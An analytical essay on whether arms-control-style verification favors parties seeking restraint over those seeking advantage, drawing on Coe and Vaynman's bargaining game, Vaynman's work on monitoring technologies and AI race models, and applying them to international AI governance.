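# Whether verification favors parties seeking agreement over parties seeking advantage

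## The claim and the terms it uses

Verification means judging from evidence whether another party is keeping a commitment or telling the truth about its conduct. States have done this in arms control for about a century, to check that other signatories of a treaty have scrapped the weapons they promised to. Researchers now propose something similar for artificial intelligence, where rival governments and companies might be more willing to slow down or accept common safety rules if each could check what the others claim.

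Some of these researchers think that better verification would not only make agreements easier but also favor parties seeking agreement over parties seeking advantage. A government or company that wants everyone to hold back can use verification to prove its own good conduct and check its rivals', while one that wants to get ahead needs secrecy, which verification takes away. If they are right, money spent on better verification would strengthen restraint wherever it went, and nobody would have to decide beforehand which rivals to trust. The main doubt, an old one in arms control, is that inspectors can also spy, and what they learn helps whoever is best placed to use it.

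### The terms, with a shared well

Suppose two households share a well and agree to stop watering their gardens during a dry summer. Looking over the fence at the neighbor's lawn is monitoring, which means collecting evidence. Deciding from that evidence whether the neighbor has cheated is verification. It takes judgment, since a neighbor with a green lawn may own a rain barrel. Looking over the fence is unilateral monitoring because it doesn't require permission. Reading the water meter in the neighbor's cellar is cooperative monitoring because the neighbor has to open the door. A visitor who goes in to read the meter may also notice that the back window doesn't lock and that there are packed suitcases in the hall. This is collateral information, meaning whatever a monitor learns beyond the answer about compliance.

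A household that would rather let both gardens go brown than keep competing for the water is a restraint-seeking party. A household that would rather compete openly, or water at night while the neighbor abstains, is an advantage-seeking party. These terms describe preferences and imply no praise or blame.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) also distinguishes monitoring that needs consent from monitoring that doesn't, in this case between states. A satellite can photograph a military base without its owner's agreement, and using the pictures to check a treaty exposes nothing new. Treaties call such methods "national technical means". On-site inspectors, cameras and installed measuring equipment all need the host's participation, and with these methods collateral information becomes a serious concern. A state that lets an inspector look at one battleship has to consider what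 else the inspector will see on the way in and out, and even what the dust on the inspector's shoes might reveal. Vaynman notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted. Access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses, a problem that she and Andrew Coe had earlier called the transparency–security trade-off.

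### The security dilemma

Much of the case for verification rests on the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. A state that fears attack buys weapons to protect itself. Its neighbor can see the weapons but not the motive, so it buys some of its own, which confirms the first state's fear. Both end up poorer and less safe, though neither meant to attack.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that how bad this gets depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether others can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. It is worst when attackers have the advantage and the weapons look alike. Eric Drexler, an engineer who became known in the 1980s for his writing on nanotechnology, builds on this argument in *Coercive Cooperation*. He expects advanced AI to improve both conditions, through inspection good enough to tell defensive forces from offensive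 ones and through defensive weapons that threaten nobody.

In a pure security dilemma, both sides are restraint-seeking but neither can tell that the other is. Katzke and Futerman (2025) describe a race toward superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, as a trust dilemma of this kind, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it believes that the other will. Where that description fits, the parties mainly lack evidence about each other. It would not fit a state that wants the lead for its own sake, because that state would still want the lead even if it had no doubts about its rival. Much of the disagreement about verification comes from different views about which of these situations applies.

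### The argument at full strength

A party seeking restraint can fail because it lacks evidence about its rivals or they lack evidence about it. Its rivals may keep racing because they don't believe it is holding back, or it may keep racing because it doesn't believe they are. Better verification fixes both problems. A party seeking advantage needs its rivals to hold back while it does not, and they will stop holding back once they find out. Every improvement in verification shortens the time it can keep its lead secret. The same inspections therefore help the first party and hurt the second.

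Drexler illustrates this with stylized payoffs. Each side chooses either cooperation (seeking a stable defense) or domination. The first figure in each cell is the payoff to the side choosing the row.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| **Seek domination** | +100, −100 | ±100, ±100 (uncertain) |

Drexler thinks that states with mutual confidence would pick the top left cell, and that states end up at the bottom right because they consider the top left impossible. But the table also gives a state a reason to choose domination, since against a rival who cooperates, domination yields 100 and cooperation yields 95.

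Checking matters here. Suppose, as Drexler does not, that the uncertain contest is worth 0 on average, and that a bid for domination turns into that contest if the rival notices in time. With a chance *q* of timely detection, the bid is worth 100 × (1 − *q*), which exceeds 95 only if *q* is below 5 percent, so very weak monitoring would be enough to deter it. If a government values domination at 300, the bid is worth 300 × (1 − *q*), and deterring it takes a detection chance of about 68 percent. Drexler concedes in a footnote that the small gap between 100 and 95 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". The side seeking restraint does not know how much its rival values domination, and cannot find out by inspecting weapons or computers. The calculation also assumes that the rival responds to a breach it detects, since detection without a response deters nothing.

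A forum essay, *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, extends the argument to parties that refuse verification. Its author counts governments and companies as machines, without the privacy rights of people, and holds that if a procedure demonstrably reveals nothing a machine may legitimately withhold, refusing it is "a confession". One example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that ignored a cryptographic method customers can use to confirm that an exchange holds their money. FTX collapsed in 2022 after spending billions of its customers' deposits. The case is weak evidence that refusal signals guilt, because that inference also depends on how many honest exchanges ignored the same method.

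That rule depends heavily on the word "demonstrably." The author admits that such a procedure can be hard to engineer and that a party can feed it selected data, so the checker must also know where the hardware is and where the data come from. One reader replied that a sufficiently paranoid organization sees any outsider with access as a risk, and that proponents often have to show that the risk is low. Until they do, an innocent party can refuse too. The author's fallback is that a party gives some ground for suspicion if it will not even help design a check it could accept, which seems sounder to skeptics and believers alike.

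### How far its proponents go

Drexler makes the broadest case. He proposes structured transparency, meaning arrangements that control exactly who learns what, so that parties can answer an agreed question while revealing little else. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) is devoted to the idea, and Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* applies it to rival powers, who would confirm what each other's weapons can and cannot do without seeing how they work. He does not favor full openness. He thinks uncertainty sometimes keeps the peace, because a state that became sure it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones.

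Drexler also comes close to treating refusal as a confession. If a state understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, he reads this as a sign of possible hostile intent and thinks it would be natural for the state's rival to respond with heavier military preparations. Yet his own list of obstacles includes ignorance of what is feasible, institutions that exist to win, and fear that the other side will exploit any concession. A state with no hostile plans could refuse for any of those reasons. Much of what he describes is also still in the future. He expects provably secure software first, then structured transparency, then defensive weapons in overwhelming numbers.

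Ben Harack, who studies international AI governance at Oxford, claims less and supports it in more detail. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can check it. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they conclude that many AI agreements look verifiable without speculative technology, and that rules for AI work in data centers could become so within a few years of serious effort. They are less optimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive settings such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles.

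In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) lists prosperity, peace and safety as the gains from verification. The argument about safety is closest to the general claim. Companies may well want strict industry rules, since one firm's disaster could ruin the rest, but they need evidence that no competitor is secretly breaking the rules. Harack says this evidence is scarce because states fear that others will find weak points in their industrial and military systems, and companies fear exposing the insights that give them an edge. He hopes to address these fears with privacy-preserving techniques, which let one party run an agreed test on its private data and show another party only the result. He writes that today's versions probably suit commercial models, but he would not count on them to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

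His argument about prosperity supports a different conclusion. A company that can prove its product handles customer data properly will sell more of it, whether it is bent on beating everyone or would welcome a slower pace, so verification in that market benefits any company with a true claim to prove.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the coordination technologies it would like to see "defense-favoured". One of them is confidential monitoring, in which two organizations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor reviews all of the first organization's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and reports its conclusions to both, along with how far it trusts the access it had. Then the operators delete the data. Forethought expects this to make possible deals that are now too hard to monitor,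 and thinks better coordination would make it more likely that AI developers can choose caution, if caution serves them all. It also thinks the useful versions are technically difficult.

Forethought also warns that tools that help people make and keep deals in private would serve companies that fix prices, criminal rings, and small groups that plan a coup. It is especially worried about AI companies colluding against the rest of society, and accepts that bad actors could gain as much as good ones, or more. It still expects that speeding up some versions of these tools would do more good than harm, partly because it thinks somebody will build them anyway, but it considers the question open.

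Even if verification does favor parties that seek agreement, whether that is welcome depends on what they agree to do and who is left out. Members of a price-fixing cartel, for example, each promise not to cut prices, but each has a motive to undercut the others in secret. They want mutual restraint and have trouble verifying it. A confidential auditor would solve that problem for them at their customers' expense.

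### Parties that are mixed, and parties that change

Each of the two households at the well may have one member who cares about the water and another who cares about the roses. Governments and companies are divided in the same way. When Drexler proposes pressing a rival toward mutual security, he assumes that some analysts and officials on the other side already want it. Verification may then work inside a government as well as between governments, by giving people who favor restraint evidence to show colleagues who insist that the rival is cheating. It can also help the other faction, if inspectors find a breach or a weakness worth exploiting.

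Preferences also change over time, as they would if one of the houses were sold. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Standard models of signaling between states give each state a "type", a set of hidden characteristics that stays fixed. Patell and Guest object that real types can change a lot, because new people take office and those already there change their minds. A rival may even expect a state to become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. An aggressive state could also act with restraint for years, then break its word once it had a decisive lead. Proof that a state is complying today doesn't rule out either possibility.

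They think reassurance might still work. Rivals may be unsure whether AI can deliver such dominance at all, whether the United States would achieve it, and whether it would abuse the position. Given these doubts, evidence that raises their confidence somewhat may be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. But verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", as Daley writes in a *War on the Rocks* (2026) analysis of how states might monitor one another's use of AI chips.

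The claim therefore depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether verification changes what parties do, so that a would-be cheat gives up a plan or a nervous rival stops racing because compliance can be checked. The second is whether the information monitors pick up incidentally benefits the party that wanted reassurance or the party looking for weaknesses to exploit.

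## A bargaining model of when monitoring makes agreement possible

A small calculation can take in both questions: whether checking changes what the parties do, and whether it gives the checker something to exploit.

### An illustration

Suppose two rivals consider a deal to hold back, with hypothetical payoffs. Each gets 3 if both keep the deal and 1 if they race openly. A party that cheats undetected gets 5, but if the other party notices, the deal collapses into an open race. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 5 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 5 − 4*p*, while keeping the deal is worth 3. So neither party gains by cheating once *p* is at least 0.5.

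Monitoring can therefore be quite poor and still work, provided the parties have something to lose. It must be better when the gain from undetected cheating is larger. If undetected cheating yields 9, cheating is worth 9 − 8*p*, and *p* must be at least 0.75.

Now suppose a party values open racing at 4. This advantage-seeking party prefers the race to the deal, so detection doesn't punish it and no *p* is high enough to make it comply. Concessions might win it over. Its rival gains 2 by avoiding the race and could give up 1.5 of that, which would make restraint worth 4.5 to the first party. The first party would then be tempted to take the concession and cheat anyway, so *p* would have to reach 0.8 to deter it. If the first party valued racing at 5.5, its rival would have to give up more than the 2 it gains, and no bargain would exist.

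So far the monitor has learned only whether the other side is cheating. Suppose it also picks up collateral information and can leave the deal and use it. Closer monitoring makes this option more valuable. If exploiting the information yields 1.5 + 2*p*, the monitor prefers the deal only if that sum is at most 3, so *p* can be at most 0.75. The table shows how much the result depends on the rate of leakage, with the payoff from undetected cheating set back to 5.

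| What exploiting the information pays the monitor | The monitor keeps the deal while | Values of *p* that support a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 + *p* | *p* takes any value | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1.5 + 2*p* | *p* is at most 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 1.5 + 4*p* | *p* is at most 0.375 | none |

In the bottom row, both parties prefer mutual restraint to open racing but can't achieve it, because any monitoring good enough to deter cheating also tempts the monitor to exploit what it sees. If undetected cheating has a payoff of 9 and leakage follows the middle row, the range shrinks to the single value 0.75.

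The table also shows why "better monitoring" is ambiguous. A method that leaks less for the same chance of detection can move the parties from the bottom row to the middle one and make a deal possible, but one that only raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 within the middle row eliminates a workable deal.

### Coe and Vaynman's game

Coe and Vaynman (2019) fully formalize this reasoning in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms when arming, like war, wastes resources that they could split by negotiating the outcome instead. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect, so they try to explain why states so often refuse.

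The game has two players. State A monitors, and state B might arm. In each period they dispute a set of issues worth 1 in total, and the game can go on forever. Each period runs as follows.

1. A either takes a costly action against B, such as an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a peaceful division of the disputed issues. The costly action ends the game.
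2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to pay for an attempt to arm. If the attempt succeeds, everyone knows at once that B has new weapons.
4. If the attempt fails, A may still find out about it. Its chance of doing so is higher when B is open.

The table lists their symbols, with words in place of some subscripts, and invented values that make the results easier to follow.

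| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Value of all the disputed issues, forever | 10 |
| *k* | What one attempt to arm costs B | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ(closed), τ(open) | Chance that A detects a failed attempt when B is closed or open | varies |
| Wᴬ(closed), Wᴮ(closed) | Each side's value from conflict while B is closed | 5 and 3 |
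| Wᴬ(open), Wᴮ(open) | The same while B is open | varies |
| Wᴬ(armed), Wᴮ(armed) | The same once B has new weapons | 1 and 6 |
| Vᴬ, Vᴮ | What each side gets if they make no deal | 6.47 and 3 |
| *S* | What a deal saves, 1/(1 − δ) − Vᴬ − Vᴮ | 0.53 |

The game includes the transparency–security trade-off. If B opens up, A may learn where B is weak, so opening up can never lower A's value from conflict or raise B's.

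**Proposition 1** covers the case without a deal, in which B stays closed and tries to arm whenever it can, and A either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race of its own. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article gives the exact condition for conflict, which is that Wᴬ(closed) + Vᴮ is larger than 1/(1 − δ) − *k*/(1 − δ(1 − λ)). The right side is the total the two states could share after subtracting the cost of B's attempts to arm, and the left side is the smallest total they would accept. With the invented values, the left side is 8 and the right side is about 9.47, so A tolerates the arming. The expected cost of B's attempts, about 0.53, is then wasted, and a deal would save all of it.

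B refuses monitoring to keep A from learning anything useful for a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A already expects. Its refusal therefore gives A no new information in this setting, which is some reason to doubt that refusing monitoring amounts to a confession.

**Proposition 2** covers a closed deal, in which A relies on its own means of observation and B promises not to arm in return for better offers. Such a deal exists if and only if

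δ × [λ + τ(closed) × (1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ −*k* + δλ × [Wᴮ(armed) − Vᴮ].

The right side is B's temptation, which is the gain from new weapons multiplied by the chance of getting them, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the most B can lose, because A can offer no more than the surplus *S* and can withdraw the offer only if it learns of the attempt, either because weapons appear or because monitoring detects a failed attempt. With the invented values, the temptation is 0.17 and the deal works once τ(closed) reaches about 0.29. If new weapons would raise B's value from conflict to 8 instead of 6, τ(closed) would have to reach about 0.65.

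Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their Corollary 1 is that the two states can make a closed deal exactly when A's own means of observation meet this requirement, which rises with B's temptation. They expect warships to be easier to limit this way than equally powerful cyber weapons, because ships are large and look unlike civilian goods. A limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one secret bomb matters less when both states have a hundred.

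If A's own means fall short, say with a detection chance of 0.2 where the deal needs 0.29, B can make up the difference by letting inspectors in. **Proposition 3** gives the two conditions for such an open deal. The first is the same inequality with τ(open) in place of τ(closed), and with the punishments adjusted because A may now strike while B is exposed. The second is new:

1 + δWᴬ(open) − *k* + δ × [λWᴮ(armed) + (1 − λ)Vᴮ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

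The left side adds up what each state could get by openly breaking the deal. A could attack B while B is open. B could take the current offer, end the monitoring and start arming. The deal has to be worth at least as much as both options together. With the invented values, this holds as long as Wᴬ(open) stays below about 6.8, compared with 5 when B is closed. If monitoring raises A's value above that limit, the deal is unsafe for B. This limit on openness is the security requirement.

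Under Corollary 3, when unilateral monitoring isn't enough, an open deal will occur if and only if the openness needed to satisfy A is no greater than the openness that is safe for B. In the special case where opening up reveals nothing of military value, any level of openness is safe for B, so a deal is always possible (Corollary 2).

In this game, each state has reasons to want both restraint and advantage. A wants to know that B isn't arming, but it would attack if it learned enough about B's weaknesses, and it can't commit beforehand not to. B would most like to arm in secret, but it does better under a deal than without one, so monitoring helps B too, by making its promise not to arm believable.

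The conditions for a deal are stricter when both states can arm and both must open up. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that a closed deal must save enough to outweigh two temptations, and that no open deal exists if the trade-off is too severe for either side, so one state with a lot to hide can block a deal that would suit the other.

### How much rests on Corollary 2

Corollary 2 is the best formal support for the claim that verification favors agreement. It holds however great the temptation to cheat, even if B could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. Under near-perfect monitoring, A would detect any cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal, so A loses nothing by signing, and both sides save the cost of the race. If the corollary applied widely, removing the leakage from inspections could make arms control possible almost anywhere.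 Whether it does depends on several assumptions that need examining.

The corollary needs short periods, because detection must be quick compared with the speed of arming. In the proof, Coe and Vaynman take both the cost of an attempt and its chance of success to be very small, so B makes little progress before A can react. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the other invented values stay the same, the inequality fails even if detection is certain, because half the time the weapon exists before A gets its first report.

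AI could make this requirement harder to meet. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a verified pause between two AI powers, one six months behind the other. A country that secretly resumes work gains a lasting advantage only if its rival doesn't respond within a certain time. Gan's illustrative payoffs are 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for open racing and 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered. By the rule from the first illustration, the chance of detection must be at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, so monitors who would take an average of 31 months to find a secret program are good enough.

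But both countries keep adding compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI systems. After a year of compliance the follower could catch up in about 8.6 months, and after two years in about 5.7. Monitors then have less time to reach the same 32 percent, so they have to work faster, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, the required monitoring exceeds that limit after month 18.9, and cooperation is no longer sustainable. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out a deal from the first day.

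Coe and Vaynman leave the cost of monitoring out of their game because it is usually tiny compared with the cost of weapons and war. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring determines how long the deal lasts, but Gan chose that cost, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in Gan's calibration a follower that overtakes the paused leader still finishes second once the leader restarts on schedule. If only finishing first mattered, a secret advance would not be worthwhile for the follower. Gan leaves out leakage, which could only shorten the period in which a deal works.

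*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a related argument about AI agreements. It proposes judging an agreement's stability by how much the first party to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. It argues that an agreement resting on verification is probably more stable than it may look, as long as nobody compromises the verification mechanisms. The parties could abandon such an agreement suddenly, but a defector would find it hard to build a large lead.

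The game also assumes no false alarms, so A may miss an attempt to arm but never sees one that didn't happen. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change the results qualitatively, though a higher one makes deals harder to sustain. In the first illustration, suppose that monitoring wrongly accuses an honest party with probability *f*, and that the accusation sets off the race. Keeping the deal is then worth 3 − 2*f* to both sides. Deterrence needs *p* to be at least 0.5 + 0.5*f*, and in the middle row of the leakage table, the monitor keeps the deal only while *p* is at most 0.75 − *f*. The workable range narrows to 0.55–0.65 with one false alarm in ten, and vanishes with one in six. Legitimate and forbidden AI work can run on the same chips, so evidence of cheating might well be ambiguous, and this assumption could matter more for AI agreements than for battleships.

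In the game, information leaks only from B to A. Coe and Vaynman reason that a state with something impressive to show would show it with or without a treaty. That seems too hasty, because they also cite work on states that conceal their strength for fear that rivals will find countermeasures, and an inspection could force those states to reveal that strength. The monitor can also lose secrets, since A may have to explain how a sensor works to prove that it records only what the parties agreed.

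In the model, both players know all the payoffs, so A knows exactly how tempted B is to cheat and how much monitoring will deter it. A real government has to guess, and a cautious one will ask for enough monitoring to deter the most ambitious rival it can imagine. If it can't tell whether undetected cheating is worth 5 or 9 to the other side, it will insist on a detection chance of 0.75 when 0.5 might have been enough. The additional access brings the deal closer to the point where it stops being safe.

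The most important assumption for this question is that conflict always destroys value. A and B would therefore do better jointly by settling any dispute, and since the disputed issues are divisible, A can always compensate B for restraint out of the value saved. The model therefore excludes rivals like the pair in the first illustration, where one side valued racing so highly that no concession could compensate it. Under Corollary 2, verification without leakage is enough when both sides have something to gain from a deal, but the corollary doesn't establish how often this condition holds for rivals who both think they can win.

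Finally, the result shows that a deal is possible, not that the parties will make one. Coe and Vaynman write that without a trade-off "a deal will always be made", but in their proofs the outcome in which B arms and A responds also remains an equilibrium. Similarly, Gan says that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation on an AI pause is sustainable. Two governments could have good monitoring available and still race because each expects the other to.

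### What makes inspections leak

Whether a deal is possible thus depends largely on how quickly leakage rises with detection. Coe and Vaynman trace this partly to what the deal limits. If the limited item is small, easily moved or similar to civilian goods, inspections must be more intrusive to achieve the same chance of detection. They compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Weapons work is small and quick, can pass for ordinary explosives testing, and could take place at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit them all.

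Inspections reveal much more about a state whose army runs the relevant sites and whose government hides the condition of its economy and the loyalty of its officers than about one where civilian firms own the sites and the press reports freely. In the more open state, inspectors learn little that outsiders didn't already know.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later turned these observations into two measures in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). The first is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much each inspection reveals.

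| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections leak, but a deal needs few: warships, aircraft |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | A deal needs many inspections, but they leak little: nuclear technology | Both problems at once: drones, cyber weapons, modern space weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies and found almost no agreements on those in the bottom right cell, which they call the dead zone. The pattern fits the model, but it rests on high or low grades that they assigned themselves from case studies, and only two cases fall in the most favorable cell. Their explanation also overlaps with others. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the superpowers' success in limiting missiles in the 1970s after a failed attempt in 1964, while Vaynman and Volpe add that missiles had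 meanwhile become easier to tell from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe also leave out technologies that serve only as components of weapons, such as microprocessors, because they think countries have little reason to want arms control for them. Their data therefore don't directly show how an agreement on AI chips would fare.

A government in the dead zone has two ways out, neither of which is in the game. It can hand the monitoring to a neutral body that reports only whether each side is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both sides have to believe that the body is impartial and that the other side hasn't planted its own people there, as the United States reportedly did among the inspectors in Iraq. Alternatively, the parties can ban the civilian version of the technology too. Coe and Vaynman give the example of the 1930s, when the powers might have banned all mechanized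 vehicles to avoid having to distinguish tractors from tanks. Spies could probably have checked such a ban without inspectors, but the powers would have had to give up tractors.

### Vaynman's three factors

Coe and Vaynman take the means of observation as given. Vaynman's follow-up, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, examines improvements in those means and identifies three features of a new technology that determine its effect on agreements.

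One is whether it improves unilateral monitoring. If it does, τ(closed) rises, and more deals become possible without inspectors. The improvement can come from seeing smaller objects, looking more often, or lower costs that let a state watch more places.

Another is demonstrable control over information. The parties must be able to limit what a monitoring tool collects, and the monitored side must be able to confirm that the limit holds. A human inspector meets these conditions only partly. The host can control where the inspector goes and how long the visit lasts, and can confiscate notes, but it can't control where the inspector looks or what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera does better, because the two sides can agree on its resolution and line of sight.

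Better monitoring can hurt because a monitor may be unable to demonstrate that it is limiting a sensor as agreed. Suppose, in the middle row of the leakage table, that the parties find a new sensor too revealing and agree to limit its detection chance to 0.6. Exploiting the information is then worth 2.7 to the monitor, less than the 3 it gets from the deal. But if the sensor can secretly run at 0.9, exploiting the information is worth 3.3, and a host that can't tell which setting is in use has to assume it is 0.9. The new sensor therefore makes the deal unsafe even if no one misuses it. Vaynman concludes that familiar, even outdated equipment may serve treaties better than the most advanced, because everyone knows what it can detect.

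The last factor is concealment. A technology that helps a state hide forbidden weapons raises the amount of monitoring a deal needs, while one that helps it hide its other secrets makes inspections safer and a deal easier to reach. Vaynman suspects that most technologies do both and that it will often be hard to say which effect is larger.

She applied the three factors to four technologies in 2021.

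| | Unilateral monitoring | Demonstrable control | Hiding violations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Much better | Mostly irrelevant, since they watch from outside | Harder, unless knowing what satellites see helps with decoys | Agreements more likely |
| Drones | Better, within limits | Worse, because they can easily change course | Little direct effect | More likely if used from outside, less likely as a treaty tool |
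| 3D printing | Mixed | Better, because production leaves digital records | Easier | Mixed |
| Artificial intelligence | Faster analysis, but unpredictable errors | Much worse, because the algorithms are secret | Easier, through faked images and data | Agreements less likely |

Part of her assessment of AI is out of date. She counts the brittleness of image classifiers, which small changes to a picture could fool, against AI as a monitoring tool. AI systems have improved enormously since then, which strengthens the case for using them to sift satellite pictures and seismic records. Her point about demonstrable control doesn't depend on brittleness, and better AI probably makes that problem worse. Before AI, a host had a fair idea of what it needed to hide. A host can no longer tell which details are harmless if it expects a capable system to combine everything from an inspection with everything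 else its rival has collected.

Vaynman suggests that rivals build monitoring tools together from the start, as American and Soviet scientists sometimes did during the Cold War, so that each side understands what the tools can and cannot extract. This would help with the tools themselves, but it would not show either side what the other later learns by analyzing the results with its own systems.

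## Models in which knowing more about a rival raises the risk

In Coe and Vaynman's game, monitoring supports a deal. Rivals can also learn about each other without a deal, and in some models of technology races this makes both more reckless. The danger is that the winner cuts precautions to save time and builds something that harms everyone. How much safety each racer gives up for speed depends on what it knows about the other's progress.

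### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins.
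3. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They solve the race for three cases: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. In each case they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

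With two teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, both choose complete safety if neither knows anything. If one team cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 55 percent, but its AI would work only nine times in ten, so its expected payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.49.

If each team learns its own capability, *x*, each sets its safety at half that capability in equilibrium. A team that chooses safety *s* against a rival following this rule wins with probability *x* − *s*, so its expected payoff is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is largest at *s* = *x*/2. The stronger team always wins, so the risk is high only when that team is weak.

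When both capabilities are public, the weaker team knows it will lose unless it takes risks. Because *e* = 1, it has nothing to lose, so it drops all its precautions. The leader can then be only as safe as its lead allows. Knowing each other's capabilities can therefore make the same two teams far safer or far more dangerous, depending on the size of the lead.

| Capabilities | Disaster risk, private | Disaster risk, public |
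|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.9 and 0.3 | 5% | 0% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 70% | 90% |

Averaging over all possible pairs gives the overall risk, which the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* supply for other values too.

| µ | *e* | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
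| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is always safest here. Whether private or public information is safer depends on µ and *e*. A high µ means that capability matters more than corner-cutting. With two teams, the chance that both are weak, which makes private information dangerous, then falls as 1/µ², while the chance that they are close, which makes public information dangerous, falls only as 1/µ. Lower enmity helps more when information is public. Halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety that a leader with a small lead can maintain, but raises a team's safety under private information by only a third. Public information is therefore safer than private information in the second row, where capability matters little and enmity is low.

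Armstrong and colleagues conclude that outsiders might encourage teams to share information when µ and enmity are low and to keep it secret otherwise. They add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust teams may need for an agreement, which is a large exception where verification is concerned.

### When luck also matters

In this first model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the rest of the set-up for two rival states but adds luck. A number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the higher score wins. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6 and 88 percent when *m* is 10.

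They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chance of winning. In their main illustration (µ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), public information is riskier than private when decisiveness, *m*, is above 6 and safer when it is below. Two rivals who can see that they are close have strong reason to cut corners if a tiny lead settles the race. If luck plays a large part, that reason fades quickly and both restore their precautions. Under private information a state doesn't know whether its rival is close, so it changes course more slowly as luck grows, and weak states keep cutting corners. Public information also leads a state that is hopelessly behind to stop cutting corners.

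It is clearer that openness raises the risk than by how much. When luck plays no part in the race, the 2013 formulas apply, and at the same values they give a disaster risk of about 49 percent whether information is private or public. In this example, then, openness adds danger when races are fairly decisive but almost none when luck plays no part.

Emery-Xu and colleagues match the model to four historical cases.

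| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | Low risk: South Africa's secret nuclear program | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| **Public** | High risk: the space race after Sputnik | Low risk: most states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile gap is the best argument for openness. Soviet leaders boasted of a huge arsenal, the US Air Force believed them, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If the Americans had been able to count the Soviet missiles, they would have had less reason to hurry. Sputnik is the best argument against openness, because the United States had given its satellite program low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed how close the race was. It launched its own satellite four months later.

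These cases fit the model only loosely. They show states speeding up, while the model is about states giving up safety. The Soviet boasts were also misinformation, which the model doesn't include. The four cases can't test the model because they were chosen to fill four cells.

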